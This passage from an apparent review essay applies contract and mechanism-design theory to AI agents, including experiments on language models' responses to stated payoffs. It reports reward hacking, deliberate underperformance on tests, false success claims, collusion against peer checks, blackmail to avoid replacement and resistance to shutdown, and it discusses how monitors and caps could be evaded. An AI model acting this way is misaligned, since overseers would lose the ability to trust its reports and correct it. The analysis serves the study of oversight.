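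Ordinary equilibria are unsuitable for this because a game can have several, and a tiny change in a payment can make one disappear. Thoma and colleagues instead use correlated equilibria, in which a common signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by departing from its recommendation. In the weaker "coarse" version, each agent must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it. The method allows agents to gain up to 0.01 by deviating and selects the most random equilibrium of the chosen type. Every game has exactly one such equilibrium, and it is differentiable with respect to the payments almost everywhere.

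The contract-writing network receives the agents' costs, the outcome probabilities and the value of each outcome to the controller. It outputs payments, and the prediction network predicts how the agents will respond. Training backpropagates the controller's loss through both networks to improve the payments. After training, the same network handles any two-agent problem with 2 to 16 actions per agent. Thoma and colleagues used the method for contracts with hidden actions and for taxes that spread jobs across machines, and checked the results with an exact equilibrium solver.

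| Task and type of equilibrium | Predicted improvement | Improvement with exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Contracts, coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Job scheduling, correlated | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Job scheduling, coarse correlated | 0.21 | 0.05 |

For contracts, the improvement is the increase in the controller's payoff, and for scheduling it is the reduction in the time the busiest machine takes. In the first row, 48 per cent of the contracts left the controller worse off than offering nothing. Thoma and colleagues think the contract-writing network may be exploiting errors in the prediction network, which would be reward hacking on the controller's side. They suggest continuing to train the prediction network on the games the contract-writing network produces.

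A controller could also use the exact solver to reject bad contracts and improve the rest. A local search starting from the learned contracts raised the improvement in the first row from 0.05 to 0.29. But both the networks and the solver assume one particular equilibrium, and real learners may settle on another. The computation also grows with the number of action combinations, so the method is far from handling a whole population.

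### Do the rules work on real agents?

Rules tuned on simulated agents may fail on real ones, and even switching to different simulated agents can expose weaknesses. On the small grid, the Coin Game contract needed higher payments with newly trained agents. Yang and colleagues tested the apple picker in Cleanup with scripted partners. Early in training, it paid much more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing, but late in training it also paid for misses. By then its usual partner hardly ever missed, so the apple picker may have forgotten the difference.

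The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with people. In *The AI Economist*, an earlier paper from the same project, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) reported that the learned planner beat Saez's formula by 16 per cent on equality times productivity in simulation. They then applied one learned tax schedule, without retraining it, to American workers recruited online. Groups of four played a version of the building game under each of four tax systems, in random order, for a bonus of up to 10 dollars.

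In 60 games with 51 people, the learned schedule did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. It did significantly better than all three alternatives on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer players. The schedule therefore still worked with people, but the 16 per cent advantage didn't appear.

The test was also easier than a real application would be. People produced less than the simulated agents, so Zheng and colleagues divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three. They excluded 14 of 125 games because of very low output, which they attributed mainly to technical problems and inactive players. They also removed trading, because they couldn't find an interface that people could use well enough. In the later simulations, a tax on the best builder reduced the income of the poorest agents through trade,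 an effect that Saez's formula leaves out. Removing trade may therefore have helped the formula catch up.

Some players blocked others' access to wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated agents hadn't learned to do. A planner can't prepare for behaviour that never occurs in its training. Training on records of human behaviour would help with habits like these. But Rawat cites a 2025 survey which warns that models trained this way aren't robust to people who know they are being modelled and change their behaviour to influence the rules.

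## Do language model agents respond to incentives as the theory predicts?

A payment to a learner in training becomes part of the reward that updates its policy. A controller that uses an already trained language model usually can't pay it this way and can only write in the instructions that good work earns a bonus. The model receives this promise as text, and its parameters stay the same whether or not the controller pays.

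"Reward" therefore has two meanings for these agents. Training reward is a number that a learning algorithm uses to change the policy, and it may never appear in the model's input. A stated payoff is text in that input. It does not change the model's parameters, so it can affect behaviour only through the responses to such text that the model learned in earlier training.

### Does a trained model pursue reward?

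Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the idea that a model trained towards high scores will go after any high score on offer. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, an agent trained to find pizza would qualify only if it preferred getting the reward without the pizza to eating the pizza without the reward.

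Turner argues that the usual training methods don't produce agents that care mainly about reward. Reward only determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces what the policy just did. If an agent is rewarded for walking towards a pizza, training strengthens that behaviour even if the agent has no concept of reward. A note from 2023 limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment.

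Reward hacking doesn't refute his claim, because an agent that writes the expected test answers into its code may just be repeating a trick that training reinforced. Models that reason about their graders are better evidence against a strong version of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined two saved versions of models in OpenAI's o3 line. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the models reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Some models evidently seek reward some of the time, but this doesn't show that reward is their main goal.

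Neither possibility helps a controller that offers a contract at run time. If Turner is right, training by reward doesn't give a model a general tendency to seek payoffs, which a contract could use. If a model does act to win its grader's approval, it may respond to clues about who is grading it and how, regardless of the payoffs in the contract.

### Promises and resources

Su (2026) points out in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that an incentive can change a rational agent's choice only by changing what the agent can do, what it gets, or what it believes. A sentence that promises a bonus changes at most what the agent believes.

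In 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks, persuasive wording had no detectable effect on verified success, though the experiment was small enough to miss a modest one. A policy that allocated real resources to the agent raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. Even with success at 100 per cent, a policy that costs 4.8 times as much gives more success per unit of cost only if the agent would otherwise succeed less than 21 per cent of the time (1/4.8). Extra computation would help a model whether or not it responded to incentives, so this result isn't evidence that the models did.

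*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether promising a model an outcome it is known to prefer affects its work. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each task came in two versions that differed only in what would happen if the work succeeded, such as which group of people would be saved. Judges who couldn't see the promise compared the two results. The paper describes a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour.

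Models can also respond to changes in payoffs that should make no difference. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves each player's best choice unchanged. But in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), doing so substantially changed how often five commercial models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The effect often went in opposite directions for different models, and it depended on the language of the prompt. A controller that started stating bonuses in cents instead of euros might therefore change its agents' behaviour by accident.

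Su proposes several measures to track such responses in a working system. Incentive elasticity is the percentage change in value per unit of cost, divided by the percentage change in one lever, such as the computing budget, with everything else fixed. The incentive-compatibility gap is the claimed success rate minus the true one, and the gaming rate is the share of claimed successes that are false. If an agent claims 90 successes in 100 tasks but achieves 75, the gap is 15 percentage points and the gaming rate is 17 per cent.

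According to Su, independent checks limit the gaming rate to the chance that a false claim passes all of them. With two checks that each catch 70 per cent of false claims, the limit would be 9 per cent. This is the share of false claims that get through, and the share of accepted claims that are false can be much higher. Suppose an agent succeeds at 10 tasks out of 100 but claims success on all 100, and the controller simply rejects the false claims it catches. About 8 of the 90 false claims get through, so nearly half of the accepted claims are false.

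### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, compared models' responses to stated payoffs with an exact prediction. The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game builds on Holmström's model of teams. Two agents each choose from a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To find out, that agent incurs a query cost and gives up the chance to answer its own easy question, worth 0.35, and it can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose their most valuable safe option.

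To isolate the incentive, Malenfant first scripted the partner, so that the team succeeded if the tested model queried and failed if it didn't. Team success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share α of it. With a query cost of k, querying earned the model α − k, and answering its own question earned 0.35. A model that maximises its own payoff should therefore query when

α > 0.35 + k

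If k is 0.10, for example, the model should query when its share is above 0.45. A query cost the model at most 0.75 in total, so querying always benefited the team as a whole.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine query costs. In the table, "just below" and "just above" mean a share 0.05 below or above the predicted boundary.

| Model | Average error of its threshold | Queries just below | Queries just above | Queries in all cases below |
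|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.013 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 0.024 | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | none | 66.9% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | none | 99.8% | 100% | 97.9% |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. Muse and Fable queried more than half the time at every share, so they had no threshold to measure. Every model answered at least 99.7 per cent of separate questions about the payoffs correctly, so Muse and Fable weren't confused about them. Fable typically acknowledged that querying paid less and then refused to "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". Such explanations fit the models' behaviour but may not be what caused it.

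Opus's small error is misleading. The model queried less often just below the boundary than further below it, where it more often prioritized the other agent's safety. A controller given only Opus's threshold would predict no queries below the boundary and would be wrong nearly half the time.

The models behaved differently when two copies of the same model played the whole game. Each agent received half the value of team success, so even an agent that was sure of its partner's help would gain by querying only if the cost was below 0.15, although the pair as a whole gained at costs up to 0.30. Sol still queried 80 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.25, which was closer to the best joint choice than to the best private choice, which it had followed precisely before.

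Fable changed in the other direction, querying 56 per cent of the time when queries were free and 6 per cent at a cost of 0.15. Its teams never succeeded. One possible reason is that refusing to query in the scripted version led to a known unsafe choice, while here the harm was uncertain. About half of Fable's agents also gave an answer in the wrong format at some stage, which would have made many of the teams fail anyway.

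Larger groups made cooperation harder, as the theory predicts. At a query cost of 0.10, an agent with one partner expects to gain from querying only if it thinks the partner is at least 90 per cent likely to query too. With nine partners who decide independently, it has to be almost 99 per cent sure of each. Opus's query rate fell from 90 per cent in pairs to 15 per cent in groups of ten. Sol still queried 96 per cent of the time in groups of ten, but those groups succeeded only 69 per cent of the time because all ten agents had to choose correctly.

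### A prompt that replaced the query

Malenfant also examined the effect of a developer optimising the agents' instructions for the game's score. The method, GEPA, gives a model records of its own attempts and their scores, then has it rewrite its prompt. Across three separate trials with Muse, average team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the query rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent.

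Muse had found that the unsafe option in the original game was always the one with the highest visible value. All three prompts told the agents to avoid that option and take the next best. Malenfant then froze the prompts and changed the pattern. When the unsafe option no longer depended on the values, team success fell to 12.5 per cent. When the unsafe option was always the one with the lowest value, success fell to zero, because the agents kept avoiding the highest-value option, which was now the right choice. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded 89 per cent of the time in the first version and 100 per cent in the second.

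In the original game, Opus also reached 100 per cent team success with each of three optimised prompts, so that score couldn't show which one would keep working when the pattern changed. Two of them used the same shortcut and failed in the same way after the change. The third made the agents query every time, and it still succeeded in every run.

The game's score did differ between the prompts, but the shortcut scored higher. A pair that queries can earn at most 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55 per agent, where 0.15 is the reward for an agent's own correct choice. An agent that uses the shortcut can also answer its own question and earn 1. The predicted boundary assumes that the team can succeed only through a query, so it does not apply when an agent can guess the answer.

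Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, optimises the prompt on sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no fixed rule solves them all. It replays each case with and without the query and credits the query with the improvement, much like a difference reward. With the new prompts, Muse queried every time and its teams succeeded in all three versions of the game, but it also paid for queries it didn't need. When the lowest-value option was the unsafe one, querying beat the best alternative only 7 per cent of the time.

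### Paying for results instead of tokens

Charging by the token, the standard way to price AI work, creates a hidden-action problem of its own. The provider earns more from a long answer than from a short one, whatever the quality. If the customer can't see which model produced the answer, the provider also gains by using a cheaper one. At a price of 0.03 per token, it earns 0.01 per token with a model that costs 0.02 per token to run, and 0.025 with one that costs 0.005.

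Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a linear contract with share α for an agent that secretly chooses both a model and the number of tokens to spend. The accuracy of a model after x tokens is

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. If each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the controller and each token costs the agent c, the best share for a single model follows in three steps:

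1. The agent maximises αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx. It stops when one more token would cost as much as it adds to the agent's pay, so αMk·e^(−kx) = c.
2. Let τ = c/(Mk). The agent spends x = (1/k)·ln(α/τ) tokens, or none if α is below τ. Its accuracy is M(1 − τ/α).
3. The controller keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α). A higher share buys more accuracy but leaves the controller less of its value, and the best compromise is α = √τ.

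When the agent can choose between two models, it compares what it would gain from each:

M[α − τ − τ·ln(α/τ)] − cb

Here b is the number of tokens the model uses before it gets any answers right. The agent switches to the better model at the share where the two gains are equal. Some pairs have no such share because one model is more profitable at every share.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to real models. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 1B levels off at 50 per cent accuracy and Llama 3.2 3B at 82 per cent. They set the cost per token at 0.005 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger. The formula √τ gives a share of 14 per cent for the smaller model and 23 per cent for the larger, but at 23 per cent the agent would still use the smaller model. It should switch at 36.7 per cent, where accuracy jumps from about 47 to 70 per cent.

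The controller keeps about 45 if it pays the share at which the agent switches models, and 37 if it pays 14 per cent and accepts the smaller model, so it pays for the switch. With an obedient agent, it would keep about 62. Of the 17 difference, 14 goes to the agent and 3 is lost because the agent uses too few tokens.

To test the prediction, Sreenivas and Larson had a bandit algorithm choose the model and the token budget for 2,000 rounds at random shares. It learned to switch from the smaller model at a share of 40.9 per cent instead of the predicted 36.7. A controller that relied on the formula and offered 36.7 per cent would keep only 30, because this agent would still use the smaller model. Offering 40.9 per cent would let the controller keep 42. As with other learners, paying slightly too much is safer than paying slightly too little.

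For most of the other pairs of models, the learned switching share was also within about 10 to 15 per cent of the prediction. The algorithm's inputs had the mathematical form that the theory predicts, which made the task easier. The algorithm was also not a language model, so the experiment shows only that a simple learner can find the predicted response.

In a smaller test, three language models made the choices instead, using a record of the last 20 rounds. They used the better, more expensive model more often as the share rose, but the switch was less sharp. Two of them chose it too often below the threshold, and all three spent too few tokens. Sreenivas and Larson didn't count the cost of running these larger decision-making models.

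The contract also requires the controller to measure accuracy, which is easy for mathematics problems with known answers but harder for most paid work. If checking costs a fixed amount, the best share for each model stays the same, but the contract may no longer be worth offering. In the example, a controller that could hire only the smaller model would not offer the contract if checking cost more than 37.

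### Should we treat teams of language models as principal-agent problems?

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that contract theory and mechanism design apply whenever one language model delegates work to others, because the agents have information the controller lacks and can have different goals.

The first reason is convincing. Each agent sees its own documents and tool results, and its explanations may not reflect how it reached a decision. A supervising model can process only a limited amount of text at once and may overlook details in a long record. Checking everything would also defeat the purpose of delegating the work.

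Rauba and colleagues support the second reason mainly with experiments on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goal. In one set of tests, models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaking secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Such tests show that a conflict of goals is possible, but they don't measure how often it causes failures in ordinary work. An agent may also fail because it misunderstood the task or because its instructions were incomplete.

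Rauba and colleagues classify scheming in economic terms. An agent that is already working against the controller and hiding it is a case of hidden action. An agent that behaves well until the controller trusts it, and only then pursues its own goal, is a case of hidden information. Monitoring the agent's work can catch hidden action, but hidden information calls for tests before deployment that a misaligned agent can't easily pass. Rauba and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what a contract with a language model would be, and suggest treating the model's release outside the laboratory as the start of the contract.

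The theory assumes that agents maximise a payoff, which language models may not do. As Turner argues, training a model with a reward doesn't ensure that it pursues that reward, let alone a different payoff in its instructions. So it doesn't follow, as Rauba and colleagues suggest, that the assumption may suit language models better than people because developers explicitly train them to optimise objective functions. In Malenfant's scripted game, Sol and Fable understood the same payoffs equally well but made nearly opposite choices below the boundary.

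The economic analysis fits best when the agent is a company together with the model it runs. The company wants money, so paying for results gives it a reason to choose a better model, even if payment has no effect on the model's behavior. The analysis applies less well to paying models inside a single controller's system, because the controller first has to find out which payoffs, if any, affect each model's behavior.

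But a mechanism, as Rauba and colleagues describe it, includes both payments and rules that limit which outcomes are possible. For example, a controller can refuse an agent permission to delete shared files, or require a second check before a payment goes out. If the system enforces these limits, they work whether or not the agent cares about rewards.

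## What if the controller does not know what an agent wants or can do?

A controller has to know what an agent might do, whether it pays the agent or restricts it. Most of the contracts in earlier sections started from a complete list of the agent's actions and their costs. But a capable agent may find actions that nobody listed, and a trained model may have preferences that its developers didn't intend and can't easily detect.

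### A contract for unknown actions

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a controller that knows some of the agent's possible actions but can't rule out others or estimate how likely they are. The controller judges each contract by its worst case, the lowest expected payoff it could get given any other actions the agent might have. Both sides are risk neutral, and the agent has limited liability. Carroll proves that no single contract has a better worst case than the best linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output.

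Suppose success is worth 100 and failure nothing. The only useful action the controller knows of costs the agent 20 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the agent had no other actions, the controller would offer a bonus of 25 for success, pay 20 on average and keep 60. But this bonus only covers the agent's costs, so the agent would switch to any free action that earned it anything. A free action that succeeds one time in a hundred would leave the controller with 0.75 on average.

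Now suppose the controller pays the agent half of the output. The known action gives the agent 40 − 20 = 20, so the agent will switch only to an action that gives it at least 20. No action has a negative cost, so the agent's average pay must be at least 20. The controller keeps the other half, so it also gets at least 20 on average.

The argument works for any share α:

1. Extra options can't make the agent worse off. It gains at least V, the most it could get from the known actions.
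2. Its expected pay is at least V, because costs aren't negative.
3. For every unit it pays, the controller keeps (1 − α)/α. It therefore gets at least V(1 − α)/α.

For a known action with expected output y and cost c, V is αy − c, and the guarantee is (1 − α)(y − c/α). The guarantee is highest at α = √(c/y), where it equals (√y − √c)². In the example, the best share is √(20/80) = 1/2. If the controller knows several actions, it repeats this calculation for each one and uses the share with the highest guarantee.

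Other contracts don't always tie the agent's payoff to the controller's. Suppose a contract pays 50 for any work worth at least 50. The known action still gives the agent 20. But if the agent can also produce half-finished work worth 50 for free, it will do that instead, and the controller will pay 50 for it and gain nothing.

To show that no contract beats the best linear one, Carroll plots payment against output and marks the worst case that a given contract allows. Some straight line through that point lies on or above all the contract's payments. If the controller offers the line instead, the agent is at least as well off. Along the line, the controller's payoff rises with the agent's, so the controller's guaranteed payoff doesn't fall. The controller can also drop any fixed payment, since it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

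The result holds even if the agent has at most one unknown action. Letting agents choose from a menu of contracts doesn't improve the guarantee. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) finds that experimenting over many periods doesn't either, so the controller should offer Carroll's contract every time. Choosing a contract at random does help. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gain can be arbitrarily large, provided the draw doesn't affect which actions the agent has. Each contract in the draw can still be linear.

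If the agent has no unknown actions after all, the controller keeps 40 under the half share, when it could have kept 60. The guarantee shrinks if an action can benefit the agent in ways the contract doesn't cover. If such benefits could be worth up to 25, the best share in the example rises to 75 per cent and the guarantee falls to 5. If they could be worth 60 or more, no contract guarantees the controller anything. Carroll warns that the model doesn't suit cases where the agent might, for instance, be able to steal all the output.

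### Agents that can hide an ability but not fake one

Carroll's controller learns nothing about the agent before hiring it, but AI developers test their models before release. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask how a controller should use such tests when the agent may be choosing its results. In their model, an agent's type includes its preferences, the actions it can take and the information it will have. A report can be a test score, a track record or anything else the controller observes before deciding what to reward and permit.

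A controller can partly verify an agent's reports about its ability by testing it. An agent that can't solve hard problems can't pass a test that requires solving them, but an abler agent can imitate a less able one by failing on purpose.

Under the standard revelation principle, the controller only needs to consider mechanisms in which agents report truthfully. Here the agent also acts after it reports, so reporting truthfully and then following the controller's recommendation must be its best strategy. It isn't enough to make lying alone and disobedience alone unprofitable, because an agent may still gain by doing both.

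Suppose an agent that reports high ability may take only action B, which is worth 5 to it. An agent that reports low ability is told to take action A, worth 3, but the controller doesn't forbid action C because a less able agent couldn't do it. An abler agent that lies about its ability and then obeys gets 3, but if it lies and takes C it might get 8, so the controller has to forbid C after both reports.

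As in the usual proof, the controller carries out the agent's original strategy on its behalf. The proof must also show that every lie available in the new mechanism was possible in the old one, which is true because a more capable agent could already send any message that a less capable agent could. For a finite problem, a linear program can quickly check whether some set of rewards would produce a given policy, but finding the best policy can be much harder.

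### When testing helps

Bergemann and colleagues apply this to an agent that chooses an amount, such as how much to spend on a project. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows it. The controller's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount. The agent prefers to spend b more than the right amount, and its ability limits how much it can spend. The controller can set a spending cap, which may depend on the agent's test result.

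Raising a cap a by a small amount matters only when the cap binds, which is when the right amount is above a − b. If a is at least b, the net gain per unit is

(1 − a)² − b²

so the best cap for a known bias is 1 − b, or the agent's own limit if that is lower.

Suppose the less able agent has a bias of 0.3 and the more able agent has a bias of 0.1. The controller wants to cap them at 0.7 and 0.9, respectively. It can, because the more able agent would only lose by imitating the less able one, and the less able agent can't imitate the more able one. Whenever more able agents are less biased, the controller does as well as if it knew every agent's type.

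Now suppose the more capable agent has the larger bias. The controller would like to give it the lower cap of 0.7, but the agent would then underperform on the test to get the cap of 0.9. The controller does best by giving both types the same cap, which makes the test useless. If the two types are equally common and both can spend at least the cap, the best cap is 1 − √((0.3² + 0.1²)/2), or about 0.78.

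A common cap can still help. If the abler agent's own limit is 1 and the other's is 0.95, the average squared error is 0.040 without a cap, 0.033 with the common cap and 0.031 if the controller knows each agent's type. The common cap achieves about four fifths of the possible improvement without any test.

Which case applies to AI systems is an empirical question. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less often than Claude Opus 5, which suggests that newer models may be less biased. But under the same theory, a strategic agent chooses its test results, so a low cheating rate is weaker evidence when the agent can tell it is being tested.

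If all types are equally able and can imitate one another, a single cap is again the best choice under mild conditions. The best cap depends on the average squared bias, so uncertainty about the bias makes it tighter. It is 0.8 when the bias is known to be 0.2, and about 0.72 when the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. This uncertainty raises the expected squared error from 0.029 to 0.044. Without a cap, the error would rise from 0.04 to 0.08, so the cap prevents much of the extra error caused by not knowing the bias.

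### Using agents to check one another

With several agents, the controller can compare what they report and do. Suppose two agents each inspect a plan that has a 50% chance of being sound. If the plan is sound, both inspections pass. If it is flawed, exactly one inspection fails, and each agent's is equally likely to be the one that does. The controller wants the agents to approve only sound plans, but each agent prefers to approve every plan.

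An agent whose inspection passed should think there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent's did too. An agent whose inspection failed knows that the other's passed. Peer scoring rewards a report according to how well the beliefs it implies predict the other agent's report. The score is twice the probability those beliefs gave to the other agent's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities they gave to each possible report.

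| Agent's report | Other agent reports "passed" | Other agent reports "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| "Passed" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Failed" | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent whose inspection passed expects 5/9 for reporting the pass and 1/3 for lying. An agent whose inspection failed gets 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. The mechanism adds a payment that cancels the agents' preference for approving, and it permits approval only when both agents report a pass, so only sound plans go through.

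Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of, as long as agents of different types always have different beliefs about the others. If lying benefits an agent in some other way, the controller scales up the scores until the reward for honesty outweighs that benefit.

The controller can also tie one agent's reward to another's action. Suppose two agents each order stock and know the right amount, but one prefers to order 10 units too many and the other 10 too few. The controller knows only that their biases are equal and opposite. Each agent loses the square of the distance from its preferred order, and the controller adds a penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference between the two orders. In equilibrium, each order is off by 1 unit instead of 10, and a larger penalty would bring both as close to the right amount as the controller likes.

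Bergemann and colleagues also construct such rewards for biases of unequal size, provided the biases point in opposite directions and the controller knows how one depends on the other. The controller can then work out both biases from the size of the disagreement. If both agents wanted to order 10 too many, they would never disagree and the penalty would have no effect. Two copies of the same model would be a poor choice for this scheme because they are likely to share a bias.

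The controller could also use a weak monitor that can recognise a stronger agent's bias but can't do its work. In the spending example, suppose the monitor prefers to overspend by 0.1, and the strong agent has a bias of either 0 or 0.3. If the larger bias occurs 5 per cent of the time, the controller should let the monitor only approve or reject the strong agent. At 10 per cent, it should let the monitor choose which amounts to permit, and at 50 per cent it should let the monitor set the rewards. A monitor with more power can correct the strong agent more precisely, but it corrects towards its own preference.

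The controller can do better still by making the monitor choose the strong agent's reward from a list. Each reward corrects one bias in the strong agent but also tempts it with an extreme action, which it takes only if the monitor picked the wrong reward. A monitor with a small enough bias of its own then prefers to report accurately. But an honest mistake has the same effect as a lie. If the monitor underestimates the strong agent's bias by 0.05, the agent takes the extreme action 5 per cent of the time.

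### How much these designs assume

All of these mechanisms assume that the agent has the same preferences in testing and in use. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that a model's preferences can depend on its prompt, and say that their results then apply to one prompt at a time. This seriously limits the results for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed its private payoff precisely in a scripted game but not when it played with a copy of itself. However, an agent can fit the theory without planning. If training removes only the misbehaviour that someone detects, the agents that remain may behave as if they had understood the rules.

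The controller must also keep its promises. This is easy when more capable agents are less biased, because the controller would choose the same caps after seeing the test results. When more capable agents are more biased, the controller will want to tighten the cap on any agent that reveals a high ability. An agent that expects this has a reason to hide its ability, even if the published rule alone would not give it one. AI companies publish policies that link a model's release to its test results, but can revise those policies.

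Peer scoring relies on rewards that cost nothing and have no upper limit. A developer that trains its own agents can come close to offering such rewards, but one that pays outside companies cannot. Even free rewards can be hard to learn from. Suppose one type of agent puts the chance that the other agent will report a pass at 50 per cent, and another type puts it at 51 per cent. Honesty raises an agent's score by only 0.0002 on average, so offsetting a gain of 1 from lying requires multiplying the scores by 5,000. If the first type lies, its reward then differs by 200 depending on the other agent's report, so a learner would need a great many trials to detect that honesty raises its score by 1 on average.

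Agents can defeat peer scoring by colluding. In the inspection example, honest agents score an average of 2/3 each. If both always report a pass, they score 7/9 each and approve every plan, which is what they wanted. This collusion isn't an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its score to 1 by reporting a failure. But agents that trust each other, or copies that expect to make the same choice, might keep colluding. Bergemann and colleagues show only that honesty is an equilibrium and leave collusion to future work.

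### Does agency theory limit the possible harm?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described two ways AI could gradually go wrong. Systems might become very good at achieving what people can measure while neglecting what they can't, and training might produce systems that seek influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this is essentially an agency problem. He argued that people would end up much worse off only if AI agents extracted enormous rents, and that decades of research on agency give no reason to expect that.

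Christiano answered that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. People could gain from every job they delegate while AI systems as a group grow richer and more influential. The harm would come later, if the two sides fought or competed for scarce resources. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. He thinks people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their wealth.

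Agency theory can't settle this part of the dispute because it measures how much an agent gains from a job (its rent), but not whether the agent spends that gain on leisure or on weapons. The theory does suggest that rents tend to rise when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, and to fall when the controller can choose among competing agents. AI systems are easy to copy, which should increase competition, unless the copies cooperate.

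A very capable agent might also do something disastrous that nobody had thought of. Most agency models are of little help here because they assume that the controller knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett has pointed out that it is easy to write a model in which the controller rewards an outcome without realising that a harmful action can also produce it. For example, a controller that pays for lower carbon emissions may not know of a chemical reaction that would lower them and also kill everyone. He suggests that economists have given such models little attention because the conclusion follows so immediately.

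Carroll's model allows for unknown actions, but the controller's guarantee depends heavily on the worst those actions could do. In the first example, the worst possible result was worth 0. Suppose an unknown action could instead do damage worth 1,000. The best contract then pays the agent about 14 per cent of the amount by which the result exceeds that worst case, and it guarantees only that the controller loses no more than about 194. The controller would do better not to hire the agent. If the contract's measure of output left out the damage, the controller would have no guarantee.

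Hanson is therefore right that ordinary delegation doesn't imply enormous rents, but that doesn't limit how much harm very capable agents could do. Economists have rarely studied agents that are much more capable than the controller, and most of their models assume that someone can enforce the contract.

### Why incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual remedies for agency problems (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on AI agents.

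Incentives work on people because people have interests of their own. An AI agent may not care about money, and a developer that made it care would create the conflict of interest that incentives are meant to resolve. Many failures also come from a lack of competence rather than a lack of motivation, as when a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation.

Monitoring is difficult when agents work faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, or on tasks whose results are hard to judge. Human supervision also defeats part of the purpose of using a system meant to outperform people. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may have the same faults. The remaining remedy, enforcement, relies on dismissal, penalties or reputational damage. Switching off an agent may be very costly once a business depends on it, and a fine won't deter an agent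 that doesn't value money. An agent that valued its freedom might respond to threats, but it would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

The objection is strongest against treating a model like an employee. It is weaker for the company that runs the model, which does care about money and lawsuits, so Kolt recommends liability rules, along with greater visibility into how agents work and attention to people other than the user. Developers can also build AI agents to record their activities automatically, which is an advantage over human agents.

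### Training the preferences instead

A controller that trains its own agents can try to change what they want, so that it needs to reward or restrict them less later. But training covers only some of the situations an agent will meet.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models that had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

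OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model on documents that describe AI systems behaving well or badly. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations like those described, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests of chat and agent work, the kind of document used made little difference.

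Training can therefore reduce an agent's average bias, but the controller is still unsure how much bias remains in situations it hasn't tested. In the spending example, both the average and the uncertainty determine how tight the cap should be, so better training allows a looser cap but doesn't remove the need for one. Training can also make the tests misleading. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* notes that training on scenarios like those in a test suppresses the behaviour the test measures without reducing misalignment elsewhere. If such training lowered an agent's measured bias from 0.3 to 0.1 but left its real bias at 0.3, the controller would raise the cap from 0.7 to 0.9 even though the agent was no safer.
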